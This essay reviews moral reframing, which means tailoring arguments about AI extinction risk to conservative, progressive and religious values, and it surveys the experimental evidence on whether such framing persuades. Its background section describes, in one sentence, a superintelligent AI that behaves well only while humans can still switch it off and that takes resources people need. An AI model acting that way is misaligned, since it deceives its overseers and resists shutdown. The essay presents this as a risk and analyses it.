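# Moral reframing of AI risk for conservative, progressive and religious audiences

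## What moral reframing is

Moral reframing means persuading an audience by appealing to moral values it already holds, whether or not those values convinced the speaker. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, give the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. They argue that a campaigner seeking conservative support does better to describe gay Americans as proud patriots than to demand equal rights for them, because patriotism is closer to conservative morality and equality to liberal morality. Researchers have also tried moral reframing on climate policy, military spending, health care and presidential candidates. Some people who warn that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe now use it when they address conservatives, progressives or religious believers.

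### The warning about AI

These people worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the case in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and counted a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes. In his example, somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

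Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explained why such a machine could harm people without hating them. People need energy and materials to survive, and an AI with other uses for those resources could take them. It might also behave well while humans could still switch it off, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals.

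The early advocates had an unusual answer to why extinction would be so bad. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a larger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents every later generation.

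Bostrom estimated the size of that loss. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length could still be lived. The expected value of a benefit is its size multiplied by the probability of getting it. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore has an expected value of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives, which is a hundred million. By this reckoning, a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs almost any ordinary good deed.

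Bostrom openly bases the arithmetic on two assumptions, that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life today and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Someone who thinks their first duties are to family, country or God can follow every step and remain unmoved. An advocate who wants that person's support has a reason to look for a different argument.

### Moral foundations theory

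Most research on reframing uses moral foundations theory to describe other people's values. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed the theory to explain why moral codes vary so much between cultures yet have similar themes. They proposed that people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns, and that each culture builds its own virtues and rules on them.

The original list has five foundations. Care is the concern to prevent and relieve suffering. Fairness covers justice, equality and discrimination. Loyalty means putting one's own group first. Authority means respect for tradition and for people of higher rank. Purity, also called sanctity, is the wish to protect sacred things from degradation, and it draws on disgust.

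Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, sort the five moral foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they mostly concern protecting individuals and treating them fairly. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they underlie moral systems that tie people into larger groups and institutions. The labels are loose, since a person can care about the welfare of a whole group or treat purity as a private discipline. In American surveys, liberals endorse the individualizing foundations more strongly than conservatives do, and the binding ones less strongly. These are differences of degree, and psychologists dispute how well they describe actual audiences.

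The list of moral foundations has also changed. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) drew on data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality, the concern for equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, the concern that people get what their effort or guilt deserves. Most reframing studies still use five foundations, but the split means that a message about "fairness" may not mean the same thing to everyone.

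The theory is descriptive. Haidt and Graham can report that many people treat disgust as a moral signal without recommending that anyone do so. An advocate can therefore use the theory to identify an audience's values, including ones the advocate considers mistaken.

### What counts as reframing

Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, define moral reframing as "crafting persuasive arguments that appeal to the targets' moral values" in favour of something those people would normally oppose. For example, they wrote two messages opposing Donald Trump for the 2016 American presidential election. One appealed to fairness by accusing him of discriminating against Muslims, and the other appealed to loyalty by accusing him of dodging the draft during the Vietnam War. Voelkel and Feinberg expected the loyalty message to work better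 on conservatives because of a value match, researchers' term for the fit between the value in a message and a value its listener holds.

These two messages make different accusations, and a reader could check each one separately. By contrast, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, gave participants two appeals for environmental protection that were almost identical in content and length. They varied the wording with help from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words that go with each moral foundation. Researchers call both procedures moral reframing. Willer, quoted by Stanford News (2015), said the most effective arguments find "a new way to connect" a position to the audience's values, which sounds more like offering a new reason than choosing new words. Whether a message changes the reasons or only the words matters a good deal for the ethics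 of reframing.

Voelkel and Feinberg assume in their definition that the audience would typically oppose the position, which fits AI badly. There is no settled opposition to restricting superintelligence. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, released with its call for a prohibition, 64 per cent of Americans already thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A wider definition suits AI better: moral reframing is arguing for one's own position from moral values that the audience holds, whether or not one shares them, and whether the audience starts out hostile, friendly or indifferent. Feinberg and Willer already use the term this widely when they include studies on vaccines, an issue that belongs to neither party.

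Moral reframing changes the value a message appeals to, which is different from changing the harm it names. The background note to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of liberties, dignity and control to national security risks and extinction. A speaker who warns truck drivers about their jobs and philosophers about extinction has picked two harms from that list, but may be appealing to care both times. A speaker can also warn every audience about extinction and appeal to a different value each time. The two kinds of tailoring sometimes overlap, since liberty is a value and its loss is a harm, but they carry different risks. Changing the harm may change the remedy needed. Someone who fears only unemployment might be content with retraining and a tax on AI companies, and would have little reason to want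 superintelligence stopped.

Campaigns also choose messengers from the audience's own group. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signatories, along with Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". A secular engineer could have used the same words, so any extra weight they have with evangelicals comes from Moore. An evangelical who speaks to evangelicals from shared convictions also isn't borrowing their values. Messenger and message are harder to separate in practice, because audiences can infer who is speaking from the values in a message. Feinberg and Willer describe an environmental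 experiment in which conservatives responded to reframed appeals largely because they took the source to be conservative.

A speaker who tells people what they want to hear changes the conclusion to suit the audience. Moral reframing doesn't do this. The conservatives who read Voelkel and Feinberg's loyalty message got an unwelcome conclusion about their own candidate. Comparing a speaker's speeches to two audiences is a simple way to check for the difference. In honest reframing, the reasons differ but the demand is the same. A speaker who asks one audience for a ban and assures another that voluntary standards are enough has changed the demand to suit the audience.

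### One claim from five foundations

The arguments below use each foundation in turn to support the claim that nobody should build a superintelligence that nobody can control. This claim is close to the institute's statement, which asks for a prohibition until the work has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably.

- Care: "A superintelligence that nobody can control could kill every person alive, our children included."
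- Fairness: "A handful of companies would place the bet, and eight billion people who never agreed to it would pay if it went wrong."
- Loyalty: "Patriots protect American families from a machine that could kill them. And whoever built it would be handing this country to something that owes it no allegiance."
- Authority: "Parents, judges and elected officials answer to somebody for the power they hold. A machine that nobody can control would stand over all of them and answer to no one."
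- Purity: "An uncontrolled superintelligence would be a plague on the body of mankind. Some things are not ours to make, and a mind above our own is one of them."

To sort these, suppose that the original worry is wrong, and the machine takes over but hurts nobody. The care argument then fails, as it should, because it is the early advocates' own reason without the calculations about future generations. The sentence about patriots also fails, because "every person alive" already includes American families and the word "patriots" adds no further reason for the conclusion. The plague sentence fails too, because it only restates the danger as a disease.

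The other sentences survive. The fairness argument is that imposing a gamble on people who never consented to it is wrong even if the gamble succeeds. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute, uses this argument in Hardin's announcement when he complains that the developers never asked humanity "if this is OK". A listener who cares about consent has grounds to insist on public support even after the scientists are satisfied, whereas someone concerned only with safety might drop that condition. The authority argument is that unaccountable rule is wrong in itself, however gentle the ruler.

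The second loyalty sentence gives a new reason, but loyalty to one's country can just as easily be a reason to build the machine before a rival does. The argument works only if no country could control the result. A sceptical listener is entitled to question that factual premise, and an appeal to patriotism cannot establish it.

Rewording an argument is sometimes useful. Someone who thinks of extinction as science fiction may never have pictured people in their own town dying, and a patriotic sentence may lead them to do so. But the sentence draws attention to a reason that already existed, so it adds nothing for someone who has already considered that reason.

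The last purity sentence causes the most trouble. It introduces a new reason, that a mind above our own is forbidden, which would also rule out a perfectly controllable superintelligence. Some of the people who raised the alarm want nearly the opposite. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to see what they called Friendly AI, smarter than humans and reliably benevolent, and expected it to help eradicate disease. Bostrom goes further and classes the permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. He mentions artificial superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could make. Many who now warn about AI don't hold this view. But a speaker who did, and who told a congregation that no such mind should ever exist, would be urging them to accept a conclusion the speaker considers a disaster.

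Reframed sentences differ in whether they give the listener a reason and whether the speaker accepts that reason. The consent argument gives a reason that most advocates accept, whatever first alarmed them. The purity argument gives a believer a real reason, but one that many advocates reject. The plague sentence gives no reason, though it may still be effective.

People disagree about moral reframing in general, and some have mixed views. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) assess learners' skill at it and describe it as a way to craft "more empathetic and effective arguments". Feinberg and Willer hope it will teach political rivals to understand each other, but they add that the Nazi and Stalinist regimes also used it and that it can be no more moral than the ends it serves. When Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to pick an environmental message for a conservative audience,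 73 per cent chose the one in conservative terms, mainly because they expected it to work. Yet participants overall felt more honest about the liberal version.

Hardly anyone favours extinction, so people rarely disagree about the ends in the case of AI, and Feinberg and Willer's remark about ends settles little. The remaining question about means is when translating the warning into a listener's own morality respects that listener and when it misleads them.

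## Whether matching a listener's values changes minds

Feinberg and Willer think that people often reject a policy because it seems to reflect moral values they don't share. On their account, an argument matched to listeners' values helps them see the policy as serving a principle they already hold. Because moral commitments shape political opinions, they then support the policy more, without changing their principles.

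If matching a listener's values changes minds, a purity message should persuade people who care about purity and do little for people who don't. Among those who care about purity, it should also persuade more than a neutral text does. Comparing it only with a message that appeals to the wrong value isn't enough, because that message may have annoyed people. The people persuaded should also be the ones who say the message fits their values.

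Psychologists who study persuasion have found that a message tends to "feel right" when it matches its reader in some respect, such as personality or goals, and that readers transfer this feeling to whatever the message recommends. Feinberg and Willer suspect that this plays a part in moral reframing, and that people may accept moral arguments without much scrutiny. In the two-step account, the listener gains a reason to agree, but a listener persuaded by this feeling may not have one. An experiment that measures only whether support rose cannot distinguish the two explanations.

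### Experiments that found an effect

The early evidence came from environmental politics. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that the moral appeals in newspaper opinion pieces and campaign videos were mostly to care, one of the individualizing foundations. They then wrote a purity appeal, which told readers to regard pollution as disgusting, and tested it against a care appeal and a neutral text. Conservatives who read the purity appeal supported environmental laws more than those who read either of the others.

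They also believed in global warming more than readers of the care appeal did. This is a little odd, because disgust at pollution is not evidence that the planet is warming. Perhaps people who dislike a policy also doubt the facts behind it, and become less skeptical once the policy seems acceptable. Advocates would welcome that change, even though the readers had learned nothing about the climate.

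In 2015 the pair published six more studies on four other issues. In two of them they tested whether campaigners reframe without prompting. They asked 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to write a few sentences that would persuade conservative opponents, and offered a chance at a $50 bonus to those whose arguments worked. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis then sorted the arguments by moral foundation. Seventy-four per cent appealed to care or fairness, and only 9 per cent to loyalty, authority or purity. About a third directly contradicted a conservative value, for instance by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law.

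Conservatives did no better. Of 84 who tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 70 per cent appealed to conservative values and 8 per cent to liberal ones. People seem to struggle mostly with writing reframed arguments rather than recognising them. When the researchers showed other participants a standard and a reframed version, 64 per cent of liberals and 85 per cent of conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade the other side.

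The remaining four studies were persuasion experiments, with 258 to 306 people in each analysis. Participants read an article of roughly 260 to 350 words, written like a newspaper opinion piece, and then rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale. The purity article on health care described uninsured Americans as unclean and infected. The fairness article on military spending argued that the armed forces help poor people reach equal standing, and the one on official English argued that immigrants who learned the language would get better jobs and face less discrimination. The loyalty article on same-sex marriage appealed to patriotism. The table shows how much higher the intended audience's support was after reading each article than after reading a comparison article.

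| Policy | Audience | Value in the article | Comparison article | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity | Fairness | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| Universal health care | Conservatives | Purity | Fairness | 0.26 (−0.02 to 0.54) |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
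| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Neutral, on skiing | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| Official English | Liberals | Fairness | Neutral, on neckties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

Half a point is an eighth of the scale, which is a lot for one page of text, but the intervals are wide, and several come close to zero or include it. The researchers estimated the effect on "conservatives" by fitting a line to all their participants and reading it off at one standard deviation to the right of the average. Their average participant leaned liberal, so in the health care experiment the "conservative" figure describes somebody at about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. These results are better evidence about people slightly right of centre than about committed conservatives.

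Conservatives who read a neutral article about the history of skiing supported same-sex marriage about as much as those who read the fairness article. So the usual liberal argument had not lowered their support, and the loyalty article did better because it raised support. Liberals, however, gave same-sex marriage 0.44 points less support after the loyalty article than after the fairness one.

To test the mechanism, the pair used mediation analysis, which estimates how much a message changed an intermediate belief and how strongly that belief correlates with support among people who read the same message. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the message's influence that appears to run through the belief. Researchers recompute it on many random resamples of their data to get an interval. If the interval excludes zero, they conclude that some of the effect ran through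 the belief.

In the military experiment, the belief was that the armed forces reduce inequality. The fairness article raised liberals' agreement with this by 0.63 points out of five, and the interval for the indirect effect excluded zero. Feinberg and Willer also tested whether the article worked because it was novel. Novelty explained part of the effect when they tested it alone, but not when they analyzed both explanations together. In the same-sex marriage experiment, they asked readers how far the article "resonates with your values". Conservatives rated the loyalty article higher than the fairness one, and that rating also explained part of the gain.

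This supports the two-step account, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the statistics. The researchers could randomly assign the articles but not the beliefs, so support may have come before belief. A liberal who had warmed to military spending for some other reason might then agree that the army reduces inequality. Asking readers whether an article resonates with their values is also hard to distinguish from asking whether they liked it. The inequality question is better because it concerns a claim that readers could check.

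The official English experiment gives more direct evidence on value matching, because the researchers measured how strongly each person endorsed fairness instead of relying on party labels. Compared with the neutral article, the fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among those who cared most about fairness and made no significant difference among those who cared least.

A much larger test used a candidate instead of a policy. In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) ran two experiments with 4,138 people in total. They preregistered one, publicly fixing its method and analysis beforehand, and ran it on a nationally representative sample. Participants read about a hypothetical Democrat running for president in 2020 on a progressive economic platform. In one version he justified the platform by equality and social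 justice, and in another by patriotism, family and respect for tradition.

The traditional version won significantly more support. Conservatives accounted for much of the gain and so, to the researchers' surprise, did moderates. Changing how progressive the platform was had small and inconsistent effects. In the first experiment, conservatives who learned nothing about the candidate's values thought they were very unlike their own, and those who read the equality version thought much the same. They had already assumed a progressive Democrat would talk about equality, so reading it changed little.

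This is good evidence that value language matters in elections, but weaker evidence that it matters in arguments for policies. Voters who hear a candidate praise family and tradition draw conclusions about his character, and they may vote on those conclusions without changing their minds about redistribution.

### Experiments that found little or nothing

*Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko et al., 2016) seemed to confirm the environmental result. It compared a message urging readers to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty" by looking after the land with one asking them to reduce harm to the environment. The patriotic message narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on conservation intentions, attitudes to climate change and donations.

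Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to replicate that work in two preregistered studies, reported in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. Appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide in environmental attitudes and intentions in either study. In 2018, the psychologist Crawford had also run a preregistered replication of one of the 2016 experiments and did not reproduce the key findings. Crawford never published the study, which is known partly because Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) mention it in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*

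Kim and his co-authors had run into the same problem. They wrote three short messages, one each for loyalty, authority and purity, and a control message made of the sentences that all three shared. In a pilot study, 64 to 70 per cent of readers picked the right foundation for each message from six options. In the main experiment, again preregistered, 705 Americans rated how likely they were to do things such as composting or turning off lights.

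For each message, the researchers fitted a line relating these intentions to political views. With the control message, intentions fell by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale for every step to the right on a seven-point political scale, which puts the most conservative people about 0.9 points below the most liberal. If matching worked, the lines for the other messages would be flatter. The slopes were −0.12 for loyalty, −0.21 for authority and −0.18 for purity. The last two were slightly steeper than the control, and none of the three differed significantly from it. The intervals are consistent with a modest benefit, but the authority and purity messages are unlikely to have closed much more than half of the gap. The messages also did not make conservatives more willing to ask for further information.

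The test has weaknesses, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Only 30 per cent of the participants were conservative, about 50 for each message. The control text asked people to protect "the places we live in", which some readers may have taken as an appeal to local loyalty. The messages also gave little argument. One asked people to protect nature "as a sign of loyalty to our country" without explaining what recycling has to do with loyalty. In the previous section's terms, it changed the words but hardly offered a new reason.

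Troy, Eng and Skurka (2024), in *Green and Good?*, tested messages based on all five moral foundations. They gave 715 Americans either a short statement about climate change or the same statement with a moral argument added, just under a hundred words in total. They measured each person's moral foundations with a questionnaire instead of inferring them from politics. They preregistered the prediction that a message would work best on people who endorsed its foundation.

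The prediction failed for climate policy support. None of the messages raised support overall, and none worked better on people whose values it matched. The researchers also asked how convincing, memorable and powerful each message was, and these ratings did vary with people's values. People who cared little about loyalty rated the loyalty message below the plain statement. People who cared a lot about loyalty rated it slightly above the plain statement, but that difference was not significant. The care message showed the same pattern.

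In this experiment, a mismatched message did damage and a matched one had no detectable benefit. This fits Joyal-Desmarais's doctoral dissertation, which gathered 4,228 estimates of the effect of matching messages to people's motives, from 604 experiments. Joyal-Desmarais places messages on a continuum from those that agree with a person's motives to those that oppose them, and argues that a campaign has to avoid opposing people's motives as well as appeal to them. Many of the comparisons in the 2015 experiments set a matched message against a mismatched one, so a difference could come from the match helping or the mismatch hurting. Only the two experiments with neutral articles can separate these effects, and they did show a gain from matching.

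Troy and colleagues also found that moral language mostly did not make people angrier at those who disagree with them, though they had worried it would. The exception was the fairness message, which made conservatives less willing to associate with people who held the opposite view on the environment and made the most liberal participants more willing. This matters to advocates who want a broad coalition, because an appeal can leave support for the policy unchanged and still make allies harder to find.

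### How large the effect is

Two very large experiments, called megastudies, give a better idea of the size of the effect. Each tests many messages at once on the same outcomes and against the same control group, which makes the messages easier to compare than results from separate laboratories.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino et al., 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. One, which Feinberg and Willer helped to write, described the country's natural monuments as sacred and pollution as a stain on them, then asked participants to write about whether nature should stay pure. Compared with a video about tying knots, it increased financial advocacy by 6 percentage points. This measure combined donations with pledges to leave banks that fund fossil fuels. The intervention also raised real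 donations more than any of the others, by 7 per cent of the maximum a participant could give. Among Republicans, it produced the largest increase in financial advocacy, 7 points, while most of the other interventions had limited effects.

This is the best recent result for moral reframing, and it involves money as well as opinions, but it doesn't prove that matching listeners' values caused the effect. The intervention took four to five minutes and combined purity, patriotism, a sense of loss and a writing exercise. It worked in the sample as a whole, which included many more Democrats than Republicans. A patriotic intervention in the same experiment ranked first on a different behaviour, writing to a member of Congress, but did not stand out on the broader measures.

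The other megastudy is more discouraging. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) tested the ten climate messaging strategies that researchers cite most on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none raised donations. According to a summary by the science-communication site ScienceUpFirst, an appeal to protect the purity of American land was among the stronger messages. But each message persuaded members of different parties to a similar degree, which the researchers say is inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages.

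The large studies have mostly failed to find that a message works better on people who hold the value it appeals to, and only such a difference would be evidence for a value match. This matters more for moral reframing than the small size of the effects. If a purity message moves Democrats about as much as Republicans, it may simply be a good message, which advocates could use without knowing anybody's politics. The fact that moderates liked the traditional candidate in 2023 also fits this explanation.

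The effects in the 2015 experiments look larger than those in the 2026 megastudy. The 2015 gains were 6 to 15 per cent of the four-point range of a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 1 to 4 points in the megastudy, though the comparison is rough because the issues and audiences differ. Willer, who worked on both, says in the Stanford Woods Institute's *How to talk about climate change across political divides* that campaigners should be "realistic about the modest effects" of one short message.

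Research on moral appeals in general points to an effect of similar size. These appeals invoke a moral obligation whoever the audience is, so the research tests moral language rather than matching. *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026), a University of Groningen meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and four colleagues, pooled many studies and found a small positive effect on behaviour. Appeals worked better when they mentioned that most people already comply or stressed that not complying is wrong, and worse when the language was pushy.

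Xu's team found no condition in which the average effect was negative, and they conclude that moral appeals are unlikely to backfire. In a separate meta-analysis of more than 400 studies, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 59th percentile, but 12 per cent of the studies found significant backfiring. The two results are compatible, because the average can be positive under every condition that researchers compare while some messages still backfire. A campaigner therefore cannot tell from the averages whether a particular message will backfire.

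### Why the results conflict

Small samples explain part of the conflict. When a true effect is small and the experiment is too, the result usually reaches statistical significance only if chance has inflated it. Journals prefer significant results, so the published estimates start out too high and shrink when somebody repeats the work with more people. The 2015 experiments are likely examples, since they had fewer than 160 people per article and few real conservatives among them. Their effects may still be real, because the 2023 candidate experiments found a benefit with 4,138 participants, and so did the purity intervention in the larger megastudy.

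Weak messages could plausibly explain some of the failures. The texts in the two failed experiments of 2023 and 2024 ran from a few sentences to a hundred words, whereas the 2015 articles were about three times as long and the successful megastudy intervention took several minutes. Length probably matters because it gives a writer room to explain why the policy serves the value. "The army lifts people out of poverty" gives a liberal a reason to weigh, which "protect nature as a sign of loyalty" mostly doesn't offer its readers. No experiment described here varied message strength while holding the issue and the audience constant, so this explanation remains a guess. It also doesn't account for the Voit replication, because the messages in the original experiment had apparently been strong enough.

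Kim and his co-authors suggest that one value per message may be too few, since conservatives draw on all the moral foundations. The studies they review are evidence against this. The 2013 purity appeal and a later version with Turkish participants both worked using a single value, while Crawford's failed attempt used several. In 2020 Hurst and Stern combined all the foundations with an appeal to economic liberty. They increased conservative support for moving away from fossil fuels but found little effect on what people intended to do.

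Troy and colleagues also point out that climate change was less contentious when the first experiments ran, and that their own participants may have made up their minds long ago. Many already supported climate policies, which left less room for support to grow. But both megastudies are recent, and they found that a purity message could still persuade people. Hardened opinion may explain why effects are small now, but it doesn't explain why a message works in one recent study and has no effect in another.

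The choice of issue may matter more than any of these. Every failure described above concerns the environment. The results on health care, military spending, same-sex marriage and official English look better, but each rests on one or two experiments by the same pair of researchers, and they have held up mainly because fewer people have tested them. The successful work also comes largely from one circle of researchers, with Feinberg or Willer contributing to the 2013 and 2015 papers, the candidate experiments and the purity intervention. It counts in that circle's favour that Willer also worked on a megastudy that reported modest effects. Even so, an independent retest of the 2015 articles would be more informative than another climate experiment.

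Researchers may also have appealed to the wrong values. Most of them assumed that conservatives care most about loyalty, authority and purity. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. If it is wrong for many people, some of the messages meant to match listeners' values did not match them.

My best estimate is that a well-made message matched to the listener's values would shift opinion by a few percentage points, and there is a good chance that a short one that only swaps the vocabulary would have no effect.

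### What one message on a screen cannot show

Nearly all these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes of their reading something, so whether the change lasts is mostly unknown. Goldwert and colleagues invited their participants back after two weeks and found no remaining difference between any intervention and the control, but only a quarter returned, too few for a fair test. Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty did find a lasting effect in a 2013 experiment on recycling, where a message built on loyalty, authority and purity still affected conservatives' behaviour over 14 weeks. Opinions about a distant policy may not last as well, because they aren't sustained by a household habit as recycling is.

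The experiments also tend to use a single text for each value. If a purity article is more persuasive than a fairness article, the cause might be purity, or it might be a vivid phrase, a better example or a claim that only one of the articles makes. Pilot tests can show that readers recognise the intended value in a text, but not that the two texts are otherwise equal. A stronger design would have several writers produce several articles for each value, and check whether the purity articles as a group do better with people who care about purity.

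Participants in these experiments also read only one side of the case, usually from a source they know nothing about, and then fill in a questionnaire. In public life, an opponent can appeal to the same value. Someone who hears a patriotic argument for restricting superintelligence will soon hear a patriotic argument for building it before China does, and may also look up what the speaker has told other audiences. A message that gains 4 points in an experiment could lose all of that gain once opponents respond. It could also hold up better than a message in the speaker's own terms, since the listener would have a familiar principle to defend it with.

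## What counts as an audience's own values

An audience's "own values" can mean several things. It can mean the group average, such as how conservatives as a whole score on a survey of moral concerns. It can mean how one person ranks their values, such as which one a given conservative puts first. Or it can mean a person's considered values, the ones they would still hold after thinking about where those values lead and hearing the objections.

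The values typical of a person's group, the values they state and the values they hold after reflection can all differ. Judging by group averages, purity probably matters more to a churchgoing accountant who votes Republican than to a typical liberal. If asked, he might put care first. After some thought, he might decide that his disgust at tattoos was never a moral matter.

The usual advice to speak to conservatives in terms of purity relies on the group average. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, for example, the psychologist J. Matias Kivikangas suggests that liberals argue for environmental protection by "emphasizing the purity of the land of our ancestors". But if, as Kivikangas also reports there, almost all political groups agree that morality is mostly about not harming others, it is odd to start with purity.

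### How different liberals and conservatives are

In the meta-analysis *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) pooled 89 samples, totalling 33,804 people who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and placed themselves on a political scale. They compared these people with 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website that supplied much of the early evidence for moral foundations theory.

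The familiar differences between liberals and conservatives held up, but they seemed inflated on the website, perhaps because people who seek out a morality survey tend to be very interested in politics. The differences were smaller among people less interested in politics, and absent among Black and Hispanic respondents with little interest in it. The pattern also differed between the social and economic political scales. Social conservatism was linked mainly to loyalty, authority and purity, while the economic left and right differed more over care and fairness.

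Two groups can have different averages and still overlap a great deal. In his lecture notes *The Argument and Some Objections*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill points out that the care and fairness differences in the meta-analysis are mostly small, even in studies that reliably found a difference. Psychologists conventionally call a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations small. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by 92 per cent at that gap, and a randomly chosen conservative would score higher on care than a randomly chosen liberal 44 per cent of the time. Even at a gap of 0.8, which counts as large, the overlap would be 69 per cent. These percentages are calculated from the bell curve and only illustrate what "small" and "large" mean here.

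Butterfill also makes a more basic objection. The finding that conservatives care more about purity than liberals do compares two groups, but a speaker choosing between a purity appeal and a care appeal needs to know whether conservatives care more about purity than about care. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), the study behind much of the advice, Graham, Haidt and Nosek found instead that conservatives used the five foundations "more equally" than liberals did. If a conservative gives purity and care about the same weight, neither appeal is a better match.

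He also doubts whether the questionnaire can compare groups. A comparison is valid only if the same score reflects the same concern in both groups, and researchers have mostly failed to show that it does. Liberals and conservatives may still differ, but the averages are weaker evidence of a difference than they appear to be.

People may also describe their own morality inaccurately. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, suspected that people asked for their moral principles give answers that suit their politics, so they wrote a survey that asked for judgments instead. They showed 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. In a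 second survey, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

American liberals and conservatives largely agreed about concrete cases. Their severity ratings for the 74 wrongs correlated at 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but their responses to the questionnaire's abstract statements correlated at only 0.37. Between strong liberals and strong conservatives, the correlation was 0.82 for the concrete cases and 0.05 for the abstract statements. Liberals and conservatives both rated the care, fairness and purity cases as worse on average than the loyalty and authority cases, and conservatives judged the purity cases no more harshly than liberals did.

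Blumenau and Lauderdale used only nine purity cases and avoided overtly political ones, so a different selection might have divided people more. There is also some contrary evidence in *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025), which describes a Portuguese study suggesting that the two sides differ in how they prioritise conflicting values. Still, the similarity in judgments could explain why the purity message in the climate megastudy persuaded both parties to a similar degree, since liberals may be disgusted by a filthy river even if they say that purity matters little to them.

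### Matching the person instead of the party

In three experiments with 3,455 people, Reinero and colleagues tested whether a climate message works better when it appeals to the reader's actual top moral value than when it appeals to the value that people with the reader's politics supposedly hold. They preregistered two of the experiments and ran those two on politically balanced samples that matched the census.

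Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Across the political spectrum, messages fitted to each person's top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about climate change, support for climate policy and the belief that action can be effective. But messages fitted to the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

This is a problem for the standard advice. If most conservatives put care first, a campaigner who sends them a purity message because they are conservatives will misjudge most of them. The backlash also comes from the people the campaigner most wanted to reach. Liberals in these experiments did not show the same backlash, so a campaigner who tested messages on like-minded colleagues might not notice the problem.

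The matched result needs more caution. Most people put care first, so most matched messages would have been care messages, and part of the gain could come from the care message being better written. The finding also fits poorly with the 2013 experiment in which conservatives responded better to a purity appeal than to a care appeal. One of the two results may depend on the particular texts used. Or conservatives may value care highly but be tired of hearing about it from environmentalists, in which case knowing a person's top value would not be enough to choose a message.

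The results are easier to reconcile with those of *Green and Good?*, which found no benefit from matching. That experiment had only about a fifth as many participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Both studies found that a mismatch can hurt, but they differ on which group it affects. In the smaller experiment, liberals rated the loyalty message as less effective than a plain statement, and conservatives were indifferent to it.

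Two people who both put care first may still respond to different care messages. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, some researchers think liberals and conservatives both judge by harm but disagree about who is vulnerable to it. Liberals see marginalised groups as much more vulnerable than the powerful, while conservatives see vulnerability as more universal and think of powerful people, and even the divine, as easier to harm than liberals do. On this view, a speaker also needs to ask whom the listener wants to protect.

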